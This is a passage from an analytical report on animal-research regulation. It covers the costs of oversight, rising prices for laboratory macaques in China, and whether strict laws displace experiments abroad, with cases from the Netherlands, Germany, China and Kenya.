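Researchers can also avoid an expensive rule by changing species. Until the mid-1980s, American neuroscientists often worked with cats, which were cheap, survived long operations and were big enough to carry the bulky instruments of the time. At the workshop where Lemon spoke, the neuroscientist Bill Yates said that new regulations then made cat experiments much more expensive and added paperwork. Over the following decades, many laboratories replaced cats with rats and mice, which the Animal Welfare Act does not cover.

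Yates compared official figures for 1979 and 2009. The use of most species the USDA counts had fallen, and only the use of primates had increased, slightly. Federal health research had far more money by then, so he inferred that much of the growth must have gone into species the USDA doesn't count.

But other things changed in the same years. The public turned against experiments on pets, and instruments became small enough for a rat to carry. In the late 1980s, geneticists also learned to switch off chosen genes in mice, which let researchers study inherited disease in a way they couldn't with cats. Yates considered these genetically modified mice the most important reason for the growth in rodent research.

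Britain regulates experiments on mice, so British scientists had less reason than Americans to switch to mice to escape regulation. Yet mice were also the only species whose use increased in Britain between 1988 and 2009. This suggests that the new American rules hastened a change that would have happened without them, although the comparison is imperfect because British law gives cats special protection too.

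Researchers also didn't always move to a species that people care about less. New techniques let them record from one animal's brain for months, which made it worthwhile to train a monkey for a complicated task. The switch to rodents also hurt research in some fields. Rats and mice can't vomit or cough, so cats, dogs and ferrets remain better subjects for testing treatments for motion sickness or a persistent cough.

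### What the spending buys

A large part of the money pays for things that plainly help animals, such as pain relief, decent cages and trained staff. The benefit of the committees is harder to show. In a 2001 study in *Science*, the psychologists Scott Plous and Harold Herzog tested the committees' judgement. They collected 150 research proposals that 50 American committees had recently reviewed, and gave each one to a second committee without telling it what the first had decided. The two committees agreed no more often than they would have by chance, even when the experiment was painful or would kill the animals.

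This result is awkward for defenders of the system, because a researcher who spends weeks on revisions might have avoided them at another university, and an animal's protection may depend just as much on where it is kept. Review may still be useful even if committees disagree. Two committees may notice different faults that are both real, and researchers may plan more humane experiments because they know someone will read the proposal. Plous and Herzog tested whether committees were consistent, but nobody has run a similar experiment comparing laboratories with and without a committee.

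Opponents of animal research are equally dissatisfied. PCRM, a group that campaigns to replace animal experiments, publicises a review in *Audit Published in Research Integrity and Peer Review Identifies Key Failings* (2025). The review found that committees give animals "surprisingly little protection" and that researchers seldom search properly for alternatives. Although PCRM wants stricter rules and the universities want fewer, both think that much of the present paperwork does little for the animals.

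The evidence on inspections is no clearer. The NIH found that about 7% of the violations laboratories reported between 2017 and 2019 were discovered during six-monthly inspections. In their 2019 report, the agencies cited this as a reason to keep the inspections, but it could just as well be cited against them, since about 93% of the reported violations were discovered in other ways. Neither figure includes the violations that laboratories avoid because they expect an inspection.

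Better welfare can also improve the data. Frightened animals behave differently, and a scientist may mistake their fear for an effect of the experiment. In *Taming anxiety in laboratory mice* (2010), Hurst and West showed that mice lifted by the tail, the usual method, were more anxious than mice carried in a tunnel or in cupped hands. Gouveia and Hurst later found that mice handled by the tail explored so little that they did badly in a simple test of whether they could tell a new smell from a familiar one, while mice carried in a tunnel did well. A plastic tunnel costs very little, and it improved both welfare and data. But researchers discovered this by experiment, without a committee demanding it, so the example supports spending on animal care more than spending on paperwork.

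Public consent is the hardest benefit to measure. The three federal agencies describe the rules as necessary to enforce what Americans expect of laboratories. Scandals prompted the main American laws, which gives this view some support. Without any oversight, the next scandal might lead to a ban, which would burden researchers far more than the current paperwork does. This is a reasonable argument for having rules, but it doesn't help a regulator decide how long an Assurance should be.

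### Why monkeys became so expensive

Monkeys are now among the biggest expenses in testing a new drug. Most of the increase in their price has causes other than regulation, though critics sometimes count that price as part of regulation's cost.

India was once the main source of rhesus macaques for American laboratories. In 1978 it banned their export after reports that American military researchers had exposed Indian monkeys to radiation, despite an agreement to use them only for medical purposes. Of the events that have restricted the supply of research monkeys, the ban comes closest to an animal-welfare rule. American laboratories responded by breeding more of their own monkeys and importing crab-eating (long-tailed) macaques from Asia.

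By 2019 more than half of America's imported monkeys came from China. In January 2020 the Chinese government stopped exporting them as part of a ban on the wildlife trade at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, just as vaccine developers needed more. Cambodia became the leading supplier. In November 2022 American prosecutors charged eight people, including two Cambodian forestry officials, with passing off wild macaques as captive-bred. Shipments from Cambodia fell sharply. In 2024 a jury acquitted the only official who stood trial. The prosecutors relied on laws against smuggling and the trade in wild species, which don't govern how laboratories treat monkeys.

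A National Academies committee concluded in *Nonhuman Primate Models in Biomedical Research* (2023) that the shortage of research monkeys was holding back federally funded research, that no other method could yet fully replace the animals, and that the United States should breed more of them. Such shortages also matter to makers of brain implants.

The latest surge in laboratory monkey prices is in China, where prices have boomed and crashed over the past few years. *一只猴子卖到20万元！新药研发太热，实验猴不够用了* (Lin, 2026), by Lin Zhiyin of the financial news outlet Yicai, traces prices through public tenders and market quotations. *实验猴价格居高不下，1只飙涨至26万元* (Lin, 2026) extends the figures to the end of November.

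| Date | Price of one crab-eating macaque in China (yuan) | Type of price |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the pandemic | Under 50,000 | Market price |
| Peak, 2020–2022 | Over 200,000 | Market price |
| Low point before May 2025 | 75,000 | A scientist's observation |
| May 2025 | 92,000 | Public tender |
| March 2026 | 131,000 | Public tender for 450 monkeys |
| June 2026 | 178,000 | Public tender for 40 monkeys |
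| July 2026 | 200,000 | Quotation |
| November 2026 | 250,000–260,000 | Quotation |

The last two figures are quoted prices and may overstate what buyers paid. But the tenders of May 2025 and June 2026 came from the same national testing institute, and its price nearly doubled in those 13 months. Rise for Animals' *Animal Research News Roundup* (2026) quotes a separate Chinese report from early November, in which a journalist posing as a buyer was quoted prices close to 260,000 yuan, or more than $35,000, and found that some breeders had no monkeys to sell. Peng's *China's lab monkey prices hit Covid-era highs on new drug R&D demand* (2026) had already reported in July that some researchers were putting important studies on hold.

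Demand is the main cause. Chinese companies are developing more drugs, including ones designed with AI, and many of these are large biological molecules such as antibodies. An antibody made to bind to a human protein may not bind to the same protein in a rat or dog, so tests on those animals can be uninformative. Sun Qiang, a primate researcher whom Lin interviewed, estimates that China needs about 30,000 monkeys a year and is short of about 10,000.

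Monkey breeders can't increase supply quickly. A female takes about four years to mature, pregnancy and nursing take another year, and her offspring must usually be two or three years old before a laboratory can use them. High prices also lead farms to sell young females rather than keep them for breeding and risk a fall in price, so the breeding colonies grow older and less productive. Buyers who fear a shortage book monkeys five or six months ahead, and an unnamed source accused some research contractors of hoarding them.

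Government policy also contributed, since China had suspended most monkey imports for more than a decade. In early November, a large research contractor said the government had opened imports, but the company couldn't predict how prices would change.

None of these causes is an animal-welfare rule. Sun's figures suggest that such rules could account for at most about a fifth of the November price. He says Chinese farms lose money if they sell a monkey for less than about 50,000 yuan, so raising one costs roughly that much, and that cost includes food as well as anything the rules require. The rules could explain even less of the increase since 2025, because the cost of raising a monkey can't have risen nearly as fast as the price.

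Welfare rules may matter more in Europe. Since 2022 the EU has required laboratories to use macaques whose parents were bred in captivity or that come from colonies sustained without wild animals. This limits where European laboratories can buy monkeys, and Lemon's figures show that British researchers pay heavily to house them. But the rules that affect demand most are meant to protect patients. Companies buy so many monkeys largely because drug regulators expect to see results from tests on them before a human trial.

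According to Lin, a full safety assessment normally takes 58 monkeys, 18 to show how the drug moves through the body and 40 to show how the body handles it at toxic doses. At 260,000 yuan each, the animals alone cost 15 million yuan, or more than $2 million. In July, when monkeys were cheaper, a drug developer told Lin that the complete set of laboratory and animal studies for a trial application cost nearly 20 million yuan, more than the Phase I trial that followed. Some companies now save money by skipping the 18-monkey study and taking those measurements from the other 40.

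## Do strict animal-research laws send experiments abroad?

Scientists and companies have moved animal experiments out of Europe and the United States, and some of them name regulation as a reason. It is harder to show that they would have stayed under looser laws, because most of them also wanted to escape protesters, save money or get access to monkeys.

The strongest evidence would come from following laboratories before and after a law changed. The next strongest is a documented move, which proves that at least one experiment went abroad but doesn't show how many others did. Surveys of what scientists would do are weaker, because scientists can say they would move an experiment without having to do it. National counts of laboratory animals are the weakest evidence on their own, because they don't record where an experiment went or why.

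### Scientists who left

The best-known case involves Nikos Logothetis, a neuroscientist who studied monkeys at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, Germany. In 2014 German television broadcast film that an animal-rights activist had secretly shot while working there as an animal carer. Protests and threats followed, and in 2015 Logothetis announced that he would switch from monkeys to rodents. In 2018 prosecutors accused him of breaking animal-protection law by waiting too long to put down sick monkeys, and his employer, the Max Planck Society, stopped him from running animal experiments. The court dropped the case later that year.

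In early 2020 he announced that he was moving his research to China, where he would help direct a new primate centre in Shanghai with room for thousands of monkeys. *International Bias* (2020), by Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal research, reports that many people on social media assumed the monkeys would be worse off in China.

The German authorities had authorised his experiments, so licensing rules did not drive him out. The law still played a part, since a country without such an offence could not have charged him. But pressure from activists had already led him to give up monkeys three years before the charge, so he switched species before he moved abroad. The Shanghai post might also have attracted a primate researcher who had no complaints about Germany.

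Anna Wang Roe, another neuroscientist, blamed regulation more. In 2016 she was closing her laboratory at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee to run an institute at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou. She estimated that her American team had spent a quarter of its time recording the dose and delivery of every drug it gave its monkeys. That is far more than the share of time specialised rules seem to take from the average American researcher, which is about three percentage points. She thought the records took an enormous amount of time, but not that keeping them was wrong. However, the day after she proposed the institute, Zhejiang agreed to build it, and she soon had $25 million to spend over five years. With that much money in Tennessee, she could have hired people to keep the records.

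Li Xiao-Jiang, a geneticist at Emory University in Atlanta, took a second post in Beijing mainly because monkey research cost less there. He said that a monkey cost $6,000 to buy and $20 a day to keep in the United States, against $1,000 and $5 a day in China. Over two years that comes to about $20,600 for an American monkey and $4,650 for a Chinese one. Welfare rules may explain some of the difference in the cost of care, but so do wages. The advantage has since shrunk or disappeared, because Chinese breeders now quote more than $35,000 for a crab-eating macaque. Li kept his American job because he worried that Chinese policy could change suddenly.

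Scientists sometimes move experiments abroad without emigrating, so a count of emigrating scientists would miss them. Grégoire Courtine, who studies spinal-cord injury in Switzerland, used to fly to Beijing almost every month to work with monkeys at a private research company, and once operated on several and flew home the same night. He was also fighting to keep a smaller monkey programme going in the Swiss city of Fribourg.

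These accounts are good evidence that research moves, and Roe's is some evidence that paperwork can contribute. But journalists seek out people who leave, and nobody interviewed the many American primate researchers who kept the same drug records as Roe and stayed.

### Laboratories built for foreign customers

Companies can move routine tests more easily than a university can move a professor. In the 2000s several businesses saw a chance to test Western drugs on Chinese animals. One was Bridge Pharmaceuticals, a San Francisco company founded by Glenn Rice in 2004, which ran a laboratory in Beijing. Pocha (2006) reported Rice's reasons in *Few rules and fewer protesters draw animal testing to China*.

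Rice first cited protests by animal-rights groups, which made it difficult to build or expand laboratories in the United States, Europe and India. The Chinese government did not tolerate militant campaigns. Scientists in China were also plentiful and cheap to hire, Beijing gave Bridge a five-year tax holiday, and the country was the world's largest supplier of laboratory monkeys and dogs. Companies like Bridge could charge about half as much as their American competitors.

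People disagree about how much welfare law mattered. A campaigner from People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) said there was "no doubt" that companies went to China to get around American rules. Lu Di, who led China's largest animal-welfare group, said the country had no animal-welfare regulations until 2004 and that officials enforced them inconsistently. But Rice said his company had designed its laboratory to American standards of animal care and had built its own organisation because local firms lacked quality control. He had a commercial reason to do so, since his customers needed results that the FDA would accept. If Bridge kept to those standards, it can't have saved much by neglecting its animals, and lower wages and taxes probably explain most of the discount.

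American regulation did help Bridge in another way. To protect patients, regulators expected drug companies to run tests on two species, which created demand that a cheaper laboratory could meet. Rice also argued that lower prices would make it worthwhile to develop drugs for rare diseases, which big companies tended to ignore unless they could sell about $500 million worth a year. If he was right, nobody would have run some of the Beijing tests without the lower price, so those tests had not moved from elsewhere. But Rice was selling the service, and his forecasts also helped promote it.

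### Fewer monkeys in Europe, more in China

Judging by national totals, primate research seems to have moved from Europe to China. Zimmer's *As Primate Research Drops in Europe, Overseas Options Appeal* reports that laboratories in the European Union used nearly 10,000 monkeys in 2008 and about 6,000 in 2011. A British government report later recorded a third consecutive yearly fall in primate experiments. In China, according to the State Forestry Administration, the number of businesses breeding macaques for laboratories rose from 10 in 2004 to 34 in 2013, and the number of animals they could sell rose from 9,868 to 35,385.

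Researchers Zimmer consulted suspected that regulation, costs and public disapproval together caused the European decline. Stefan Treue, director of the German Primate Center in Göttingen, warned that "a lot of this research will move abroad".

Most of this fall came before the EU's current law applied, so the timing doesn't fit that law as an explanation. The EU adopted its directive in 2010, member states did not have to apply it until 2013, and the Netherlands wrote it into national law in 2014. However, laboratories may have prepared early, and some countries already had strict national laws.

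A fairly small drop in the number of drugs in development could also explain a fall of 4,000 monkeys. The European figures include tests for industry, and a full safety assessment of one drug in China takes 58 monkeys. If European assessments used similar numbers, about 70 fewer drugs in development would account for the whole difference. Companies might have moved some of those tests to China, but they might also have dropped the drugs.

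The Chinese figures count the monkeys that farms had permission to sell at home or overseas, and most of the animals went to drug companies and researchers in other countries. A French laboratory that bought macaques from a Chinese farm would have contributed to China's growth without moving any experiments there. China also had its own reasons to expand. Its government made primate models of disease a national goal in 2011, and the science ministry put 25 million yuan into them in 2014. Much of the recent demand comes from Chinese companies testing their own drugs.

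National totals of animal experiments can't show whether experiments moved abroad. Suppose Europe and China each run 10,000 monkey experiments a year. European scientists then abandon 4,000 of theirs because cell cultures work better, and Chinese scientists start 4,000 new ones on Chinese drugs. The totals are now 6,000 and 14,000, the same as if 4,000 experiments had moved from Europe to China. To tell whether any had moved, a researcher would need to know who paid for each experiment and where it would otherwise have taken place. The study of battery recycling in Mexico could use trade records, but customs offices don't record experiments.

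More recent Dutch figures have the same problem. *Dierproeven* (2026), a letter from the Dutch agriculture ministry, reports that the use of laboratory animals of all species fell by 20% between 2015 and 2024. The state secretary welcomed this as progress, but the total covers only animals used in the Netherlands, so it can't show whether scientists replaced experiments or moved them abroad.

### What researchers say they would do

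In March 2017 Bressers, van den Elzen and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Policy driven changes in animal research practices*. They analysed answers from 367 academics, about three quarters of whom worked in the Netherlands. The Dutch government had recently set a goal of leading the world in animal-free innovation by 2025, and 71% of the academics thought this was unachievable in their own field.

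The respondents who worked with animals, about 270 people, were then asked whether they would consider moving elsewhere if their animal research were no longer allowed where they worked. 46% said they would consider moving themselves or their research, 23% said maybe and 31% said no. Researchers already working outside their native country were more willing to move (67%) than those working at home (41%). People in their thirties were the most willing age group.

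Bressers and colleagues conclude that a majority would consider migrating, but this is true only if the majority includes people who answered "maybe". The question also described a ban, so the answers are a poor guide to what would happen if a law merely added six months of paperwork. "Another place" could also mean another institute or, in the United States, another state, rather than another country.

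The sample may also exaggerate the danger. The team emailed invitations and asked people to pass the survey on, so the response rate is unknown, and those most worried about restrictions had the most reason to reply. But the 46% may understate how much research would go abroad. Many of the people who answered "no" or "maybe" added that they would work with a foreign institute instead of moving, as Courtine did, so their animal experiments would still take place abroad.

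The Dutch Research Council (NWO) ran a second survey in July 2025, after a vote in the Dutch parliament to phase out public money for experiments at the country's main primate centre. It asked a network of life scientists what the change would mean. They had just over three days to reply, and 227 did, of whom only 22 did research with primates. The results are attached to *Dringende oproep* (2025), an appeal to senators from Stichting Informatie Dierproeven, a foundation that informs the public about animal research.

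Among respondents, 87% said their field still had relevant questions that "may require" captive primates, 88% said the vote would limit research in their field, and 94% did not expect alternatives to replace all of their field's primate research within five years. These figures measure respondents' support for primate research. They don't show how many would emigrate, because the survey had no question about emigration.

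Respondents mentioned research moving abroad only when they described the likely consequences in their own words. Asked about Dutch biomedical research in general, 36 wrote that research would move abroad. Asked about their own work, 21 mentioned primate research moving to other countries. Most of these answers are predictions about colleagues or about where a test would take place. Two people expected more unforeseen casualties in Phase I trials, and two thought that studies in people would have to start earlier. Critics of regulation fear this kind of riskier testing, but so few answers can only suggest that it might happen.

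The survey's organisers acknowledged that their respondents were not a balanced sample of life scientists. The European Animal Research Association's *Dutch survey warns for amendment threatening vital NHP research* (2025) omitted this caveat and the fact that only a tenth of the respondents worked with primates. It presented the 87% as the view of "Dutch researchers across disciplines".

Researchers who say they would consider leaving may not actually go. To move abroad, a primate researcher needs a job offer, a new grant, trained staff and new authorisation for the experiments. Monkeys are difficult to ship, and an animal that has spent a year learning a task may have to stay behind. The researcher's partner may not want to move. Someone who hopes to stop a law also has a reason to tell a survey that it would drive people away. However, some people who had no plans to leave might still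 accept an attractive offer.

### The Dutch primate centre

The same vote nearly tested these predictions. The Biomedical Primate Research Centre (BPRC) in Rijswijk keeps about 1,000 macaques and mostly studies infectious diseases, but also Parkinson's and Alzheimer's. In 2022 the lower house of the Dutch parliament asked whether the country could do fewer primate experiments without harming essential medical research. The government appointed a committee, and in March 2025 Bijker and colleagues set out four policies without recommending any.

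| Scenario | What the government would do | Main losses and risks the committee listed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Phase out | Stop funding the centre and care for its monkeys until they die | Complete dependence on foreign research, a weaker response to pandemics, no view of the quality of facilities abroad, lost expertise |
| 2. Reduce | Fund research on dangerous infections, and perhaps on some other serious diseases | Some lines of research end, good researchers may leave, some studies have too few monkeys |
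| 3. Maintain | Keep the current research and improve welfare | No reduction, and too little attention to public unease |
| 4. Possibly increase | Allow more experiments if alternatives fall short, and seek a single European centre | No reduction on Dutch soil, and too little attention to public unease |

The committee expected the first two policies to push research abroad. It also thought the first would put the Netherlands in the ethically difficult position of refusing to do primate research while using the medicines that came from it. It based these judgments on published research and interviews, and did not estimate how many projects or people would leave the country.

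According to the report, Dutch laboratories do not carry out the primate safety tests that the law requires for drugs and medical materials. Dutch companies already have to get those results from other countries, so closing the centre could not send that testing abroad. This weakens part of the case for keeping the centre, but closing it could still displace research into diseases and early tests of whether a vaccine or drug works.

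In April 2025 the Dutch government chose to keep the number of experiments steady for five years. On 3 July the lower house voted by 76 to 74 for an amendment from Ines Kostić of the Party for the Animals. According to the text published by the Senate, the amendment left the centre's €12.5 million subsidy intact but reserved a growing share for non-animal methods, from €2.5 million in 2025 to the full amount in 2030. Its sponsors said they wanted the committee's second scenario, but withdrawing all public money for experiments looked more like the first.

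This decision concerned funding and did not ban anything. The centre could have looked for other money, and universities and companies could still have applied for permission to experiment on primates. The Netherlands Institute for Neuroscience in Amsterdam, which keeps 16 to 20 macaques for research on vision, would have been outside the government's direct control. Critics said the centre could not maintain its colony without the subsidy and would have to close. But if scientists had then moved abroad, their departure would have revealed little about the effect of stricter welfare rules, because losing funding can drive people abroad in any field.

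Scientific and medical organisations campaigned hard against the amendment. A letter attached to *Dringende oproep* told senators that the research would move to countries with less transparent rules and lower welfare standards rather than stop. The education minister still promised on 2 October to carry out the amendment in full, according to an answer published by the Eerste Kamer. On 28 October 2025 the Senate passed the budget that contained the amendment.

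The Dutch elected a new lower house the next day, and the centre lobbied hard to save its research. In March 2026 the new house voted to reverse the phase-out, and the Senate confirmed the reversal on 30 June.

During those eight months, Jinte Middeldorp, who heads the centre's department of neurobiology and ageing, wondered whether to start new projects or apply for new grants (Schenkman, 2026, *Dutch primate center awaits October animal research debate*). She and her colleagues "decided to just keep going" and hoped to find other funders. Her department began a study of Parkinson's disease with two monkeys. She said the science suffered because the effort to save the centre took up time.

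The threat disrupted research but, by this account, didn't send it abroad. That is evidence against the predictions of the previous summer, but it doesn't refute them, because eight months is a short time to arrange a move and the staff knew after the election that the decision might not last. If the phase-out had gone ahead, Middeldorp might have chosen differently.

In July 2026 the new education minister, Rianne Letschert, announced the "provisional retention" of primate research. Her letter to parliament, Rijksoverheid's *Toekomst van onderzoek met apen in Nederland* (2026), limits the centre to at most 120 to 150 primate experiments a year. The centre must also raise the share of its subsidy spent on non-animal methods from 17% to 30% by 2030. An independent review that year will assess whether the number of experiments can fall.

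A central part of her reasoning was that ending the research would make the Netherlands more dependent on countries outside Europe, including for drug development. She accepted that laboratories there might do the work well, but said Dutch authorities had less insight into its quality and the animals' welfare, which would leave them more uncertain when assessing a new medicine. Her argument applies most clearly to future disease research, since the compulsory safety tests already take place elsewhere.

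Parliament returned to the subject in the autumn but did not end the funding. Hart van Nederland's *Apenproeven onder vuur* (2026) reported that Letschert told a committee debate on 15 October it was "too early" to stop the experiments. In the broadcaster's panel, 59% would allow monkey experiments only where no good alternative existed, and 29% wanted to ban them. On 29 October, Kostić's *Motie van het lid Kostić over een strategie opstellen voor een proefdiervrije* (2026) asked the government for a strategy for a society without animal experiments, with measurable goals and a timetable, but did not propose cutting the centre's money. On 12 November, Letschert forwarded her answers to senators' questions to the lower house in *Afschrift brief aan de Eerste Kamer betreffende mijn reactie op vragen* (2026).

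Merel Langelaar, the centre's director, thinks it is fairly safe under the present government, but she told Schenkman that it remains "completely dependent on the politics and elections". That uncertainty could itself push research abroad, because a scientist planning a ten-year project may prefer a country where the project's future doesn't depend on the next election.

### A study that could settle it

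A better study would copy the design of the battery research but track laboratories instead of recycling plants. Researchers would list every laboratory doing the newly restricted experiments, including those that later closed, and record whether each project continued, stopped, switched species or moved. They would do the same in a country where the law didn't change.

The comparison matters because some research moves abroad every year anyway. In an invented example, 10 of 100 laboratories send monkey experiments abroad in the five years before a new law, and 22 do in the five years after it. In the comparison country, the number rises from 10 to 16 over the same period, perhaps because foreign laboratories have improved. The law therefore accounts for 6 of the 12 extra laboratories. Without the comparison, a researcher would have attributed all 12 to the law.

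If a Dutch experiment moves to Germany, the Dutch total falls by one and the German total rises by one, so a study comparing the two totals would count the move twice. Researchers would do better to track each project, or to choose a comparison country unlikely to receive the displaced work.

Published papers could help, because many name both the committee that approved the animal experiments and the authors' universities. A paper by Swiss scientists with approval from a committee in Beijing would reveal an arrangement like Courtine's, which doesn't appear in migration figures. The EU directive could also provide a test, because member states wrote it into law at different times and started from different rules. Primate research alone would probably be too small for this, since only two Dutch institutions do it. Including rodent research would add far more laboratories, but scientists who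 need only mice may have less reason to move.

Such a study could also measure how many of the scientists who say they would leave actually do. Before a law takes effect, the researchers could ask named scientists the question that Bressers and colleagues asked, then check five years later who had moved. If only one in ten of those who said yes had moved, the 46% would translate to about 5% of animal researchers leaving after a ban.

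## If animal research moves abroad, has the law failed?

If a country tightens its rules on animal experiments and some experiments move abroad, whether the law has failed depends on what it was meant to achieve, how many experiments left and how the animals fare in the foreign laboratories.

Germany's egg industry offers a warning. After the country banned the culling of male chicks, exports of live chicks to neighbours such as Poland rose, and hatcheries there presumably still kill most of them. The philosopher Nico Müller, in *Why Not Phase Out Animal Experimentation?* (2024), uses this example to introduce what he calls the argument from displacement:

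1. The purpose of a phase-out plan is to reduce animal suffering in science.
2. The plan only moves animal experiments abroad.
3. Moving them abroad doesn't reduce the suffering, and may increase it.
4. So the plan doesn't achieve its purpose.

Before Switzerland's 2022 referendum on banning animal experiments, a poll found that the worry about research moving abroad did more than any other concern to turn people against the ban.

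### Müller's plan and his replies

Most of Müller's replies depend on the details of the plan he has in mind. An invented country gives itself 30 years to end the harmful animal experiments that its government funds or requires. It moves research money from animal to non-animal projects without cutting the total, retrains scientists, pays for new equipment and offers companies tax breaks. Scientists increasingly have to attend "helpathons", where colleagues help them redesign their studies without animals, before they can get a licence. A committee checks progress against targets. The country bans nothing, and companies may continue animal experiments with their own money. Müller argues that a ban by itself isn't a plan, just as forbidding a smoker cigarettes doesn't give them a plan for quitting.

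He accepts that reducing suffering is one of the plan's main purposes, but not the only one. The country may also want to lead the world in new methods, and if other countries copy them, suffering could fall indirectly. The plan could therefore succeed in more than one way. But a government that promised voters less suffering would still have to show that suffering had fallen somewhere.

Müller answers the second premise by arguing that public money largely stays in the country when researchers leave. If a monkey researcher emigrates, the grant can go to someone who works on human cells. This requires enough good projects to fund, and judging by his own Swiss figures, there may be too few. In 2023 the national science foundation granted about 212 million francs for basic biology and medicine, where most Swiss animal experiments take place. In social and preventive medicine, which relies less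 on animals, applicants requested only about 160 million, and the foundation considered about 27 million of that worth funding. Müller would therefore withdraw money from animal research only as good alternatives became available, which protects the science but could make the plan very slow.

He adds that neighbouring countries have no plan to increase their spending on animal research. Researchers who emigrated would compete for limited grants, some of which would have paid for animal experiments anyway, so the worldwide number of experiments would fall a little. This argument is plausible only if foreign budgets are fixed. But Zhejiang University found $25 million for Anna Wang Roe when she left Tennessee, and a company that moves its tests abroad takes its own money with it.

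The supply of monkeys may limit monkey research more than money does. According to Peng, buyers had fully booked China's colonies by July 2026, so a European study that moves there during the shortage may displace a Chinese one without increasing the total number of studies.

Müller's boldest reply concerns the third premise. A critic might say that some questions can be answered only with animals, so scientists elsewhere will take them up. Müller answers that science is largely a way of solving practical problems, and that most problems have several solutions. For example, a country that concentrated on personalised medicine might make discoveries that drew foreign scientists away from animal experiments. He concedes that this isn't guaranteed. Foreign laboratories will copy a method if it works better or costs less, and for safety tests, their regulators must also accept the results.

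### Strict licensing without new money

Critics of regulation usually object to a law that makes permission slower or harder to get and provides no money for alternatives. Müller's replies mostly don't cover such a law. He says himself that stricter regulation is only one tool and doesn't amount to a plan.

If the implant company's macaque experiments need an extra year of review, nobody retrains its engineers or pays for a substitute. The company is privately funded, so it can take its money abroad. European licensing applies in full to privately funded experiments, which Müller's plan allows to continue. The licensing law therefore burdens the businesses that can move most easily, while his plan largely spares them.

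His point about limited foreign grants still applies to university scientists. Unlike his plan, strict licensing can also improve the lives of animals in the experiments that stay. The formula for injuries to patients applies here too. Suppose 100 experiments each cause one unit of suffering. A new rule cuts this by 20% in those that stay, but those that move cause twice as much as before. The rule increases total suffering if 17 or more move. If foreign laboratories are only as bad as the domestic ones used to be, the total cannot rise above its old level, however many experiments move.

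More experiments would have to move abroad to cancel out the benefits of a complete ban, because it removes all the suffering at home. With the same foreign laboratories, total suffering would rise only if more than 50 of the 100 experiments moved. That is a larger share than the 46% of animal researchers who told Bressers and colleagues they would even consider moving after a ban. The amounts of suffering in this example are invented, and nobody can measure suffering this precisely. But the example shows that some displacement doesn't make a law useless, and that a rule's benefits are easiest to cancel out when they are small.

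Governments have begun to adopt parts of Müller's approach. The US Environmental Protection Agency dropped its plan to end tests on mammals by 2035, but recommitted to it in January 2026, according to Humane World for Animals (2026). Britain published a strategy for phasing out animal testing in November 2025, which an editorial in The Guardian welcomed. The NIH has put $87 million into a centre for organoids, small clumps of human tissue grown for research, according to the *Progress Report* (2026) from NAVS, an anti-vivisection group. But NAVS complained in mid-2026 that the NIH had no clear timetable and had announced no shift in its budget. The NIH has thus provided some of the funding Müller wants, but not the milestones. The Dutch primate centre's new terms are closer to Müller's approach because they include both funding and milestones.

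### The case for doing it at home

Opponents of restrictions have concerns beyond the number of animals used. The Economist's *Attitudes towards experimenting on monkeys are diverging* (2021) warned that Europe and America might leave research they consider unethical to other countries. If Chinese scientists developed a treatment for Alzheimer's by experimenting on monkeys, Western governments would have to use it or deny it to their patients. An editorial in the same magazine, quoted in Speaking of Research's *The Economist sounds the alarm*, said refusing it would be nearly impossible. The editorial called it "hypocrisy" to leave the "dirty work" to others while adding to demand for it, and concluded that Western countries should do the research themselves, to their own standards.

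Dependence on other countries would matter especially for brain implants. Scientists used monkeys to develop prosthetic limbs controlled by the brain. In 2021, several Chinese and Japanese laboratories kept lines of genetically modified monkeys, while no American or European laboratory did. The Economist expected companies to grow up around the research. Governments that distrust Chinese equipment in their phone networks would probably object even more to Chinese implants in their citizens' brains.

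A country that stops animal research also loses people who know how to do it. It can repeal a law quickly, but rebuilding a macaque colony takes years, and experienced surgeons and vets may have retired or emigrated. The United States could face this problem without passing a ban. According to The Transmitter's *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future* (2026), the country's seven federal primate centres were designed to last a century, but after about 60 years they are struggling with flat funding and political pressure while China builds up its own. Moving research abroad also weakens oversight, since European inspectors can't inspect laboratories in China.

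These are serious drawbacks, and counting animals doesn't capture them. The welfare argument is weaker. The Economist reported that researchers respected China's monkey farms, while suppliers in Vietnam and Cambodia came closer to taking animals from the wild, so the harm depends on where the research goes. The magazine also attributed most of the growth in East Asia's research to domestic programmes. If a European laboratory had kept its monkeys, a Shanghai laboratory might still have used its own, and the European work would then have added to the number of monkeys used worldwide.

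### PETA and the research lobby

The argument resumed on 8 August 2026, when The Economist (2026) published an article headed "Republicans and Democrats uniting against animal testing are wrong". On 31 August PETA (2026) publicised its letter in the magazine accusing research lobbyists of "pressing a well-worn panic button" about China. Kathy Guillermo, a senior vice president of PETA, wrote that "there will be no need to outsource anything" as American agencies adopt organoids and computer models. She added that China was itself asking foreign scientists for advice on non-animal methods.

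The National Association for Biomedical Research (NABR), which lobbies for American animal research, assumes the opposite. In *Oppose the PRIMATE Act*, its campaign against a bill to restrict monkey imports, NABR maintains that many critical areas of drug development still have no validated alternatives. Its president, Matthew Bailey, urged the NIH to adopt new methods as scientists validate them but keep the facilities for animal research.

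Both sides are generalising about thousands of different tests. A company has little reason to pay for monkeys in China if a cell test gives it the data it needs and regulators accept the results. Otherwise, the company still needs the monkeys, and PETA's confidence is misplaced. NABR refers only to "many" areas, so there may be others in which a restriction would displace very little research. PETA cites the high failure rate of drugs that did well in animals, but this doesn't show that the alternatives would have done better.

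PETA's position has also changed. In 2006 one of its campaigners had no doubt that companies were going to China to get around American rules. New methods may have removed the reason to go since then, but Guillermo's letter only predicts that they will, and both PETA and NABR have an interest in the answer. China's adoption of non-animal methods would support Müller's hope that countries copy one another.

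### Baboons in Nairobi

Some research goes abroad because the scientists' own country would forbid it, a practice ethicists call ethics dumping. Chatfield and Morton (2018), in *The Use of Non-human Primates in Research*, describe a British neuroscientist who worked with wild-caught baboons at an institute in Nairobi. His team was looking for treatments for stroke, spinal cord injury and motor neurone disease. In 2013 the British Union for the Abolition of Vivisection investigated undercover and filmed the animals' conditions, which it called disturbing.

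The professor accepted that Britain would not have permitted the experiments and that welfare standards were lower in Nairobi, though he said they had improved greatly. He thought it kinder to use a baboon that had spent four or five years in the wild than to breed one in captivity. The institute denied doing harmful research and said people would otherwise have killed the baboons as pests. The university stopped the experiments in 2014 after a student petition and public pressure.

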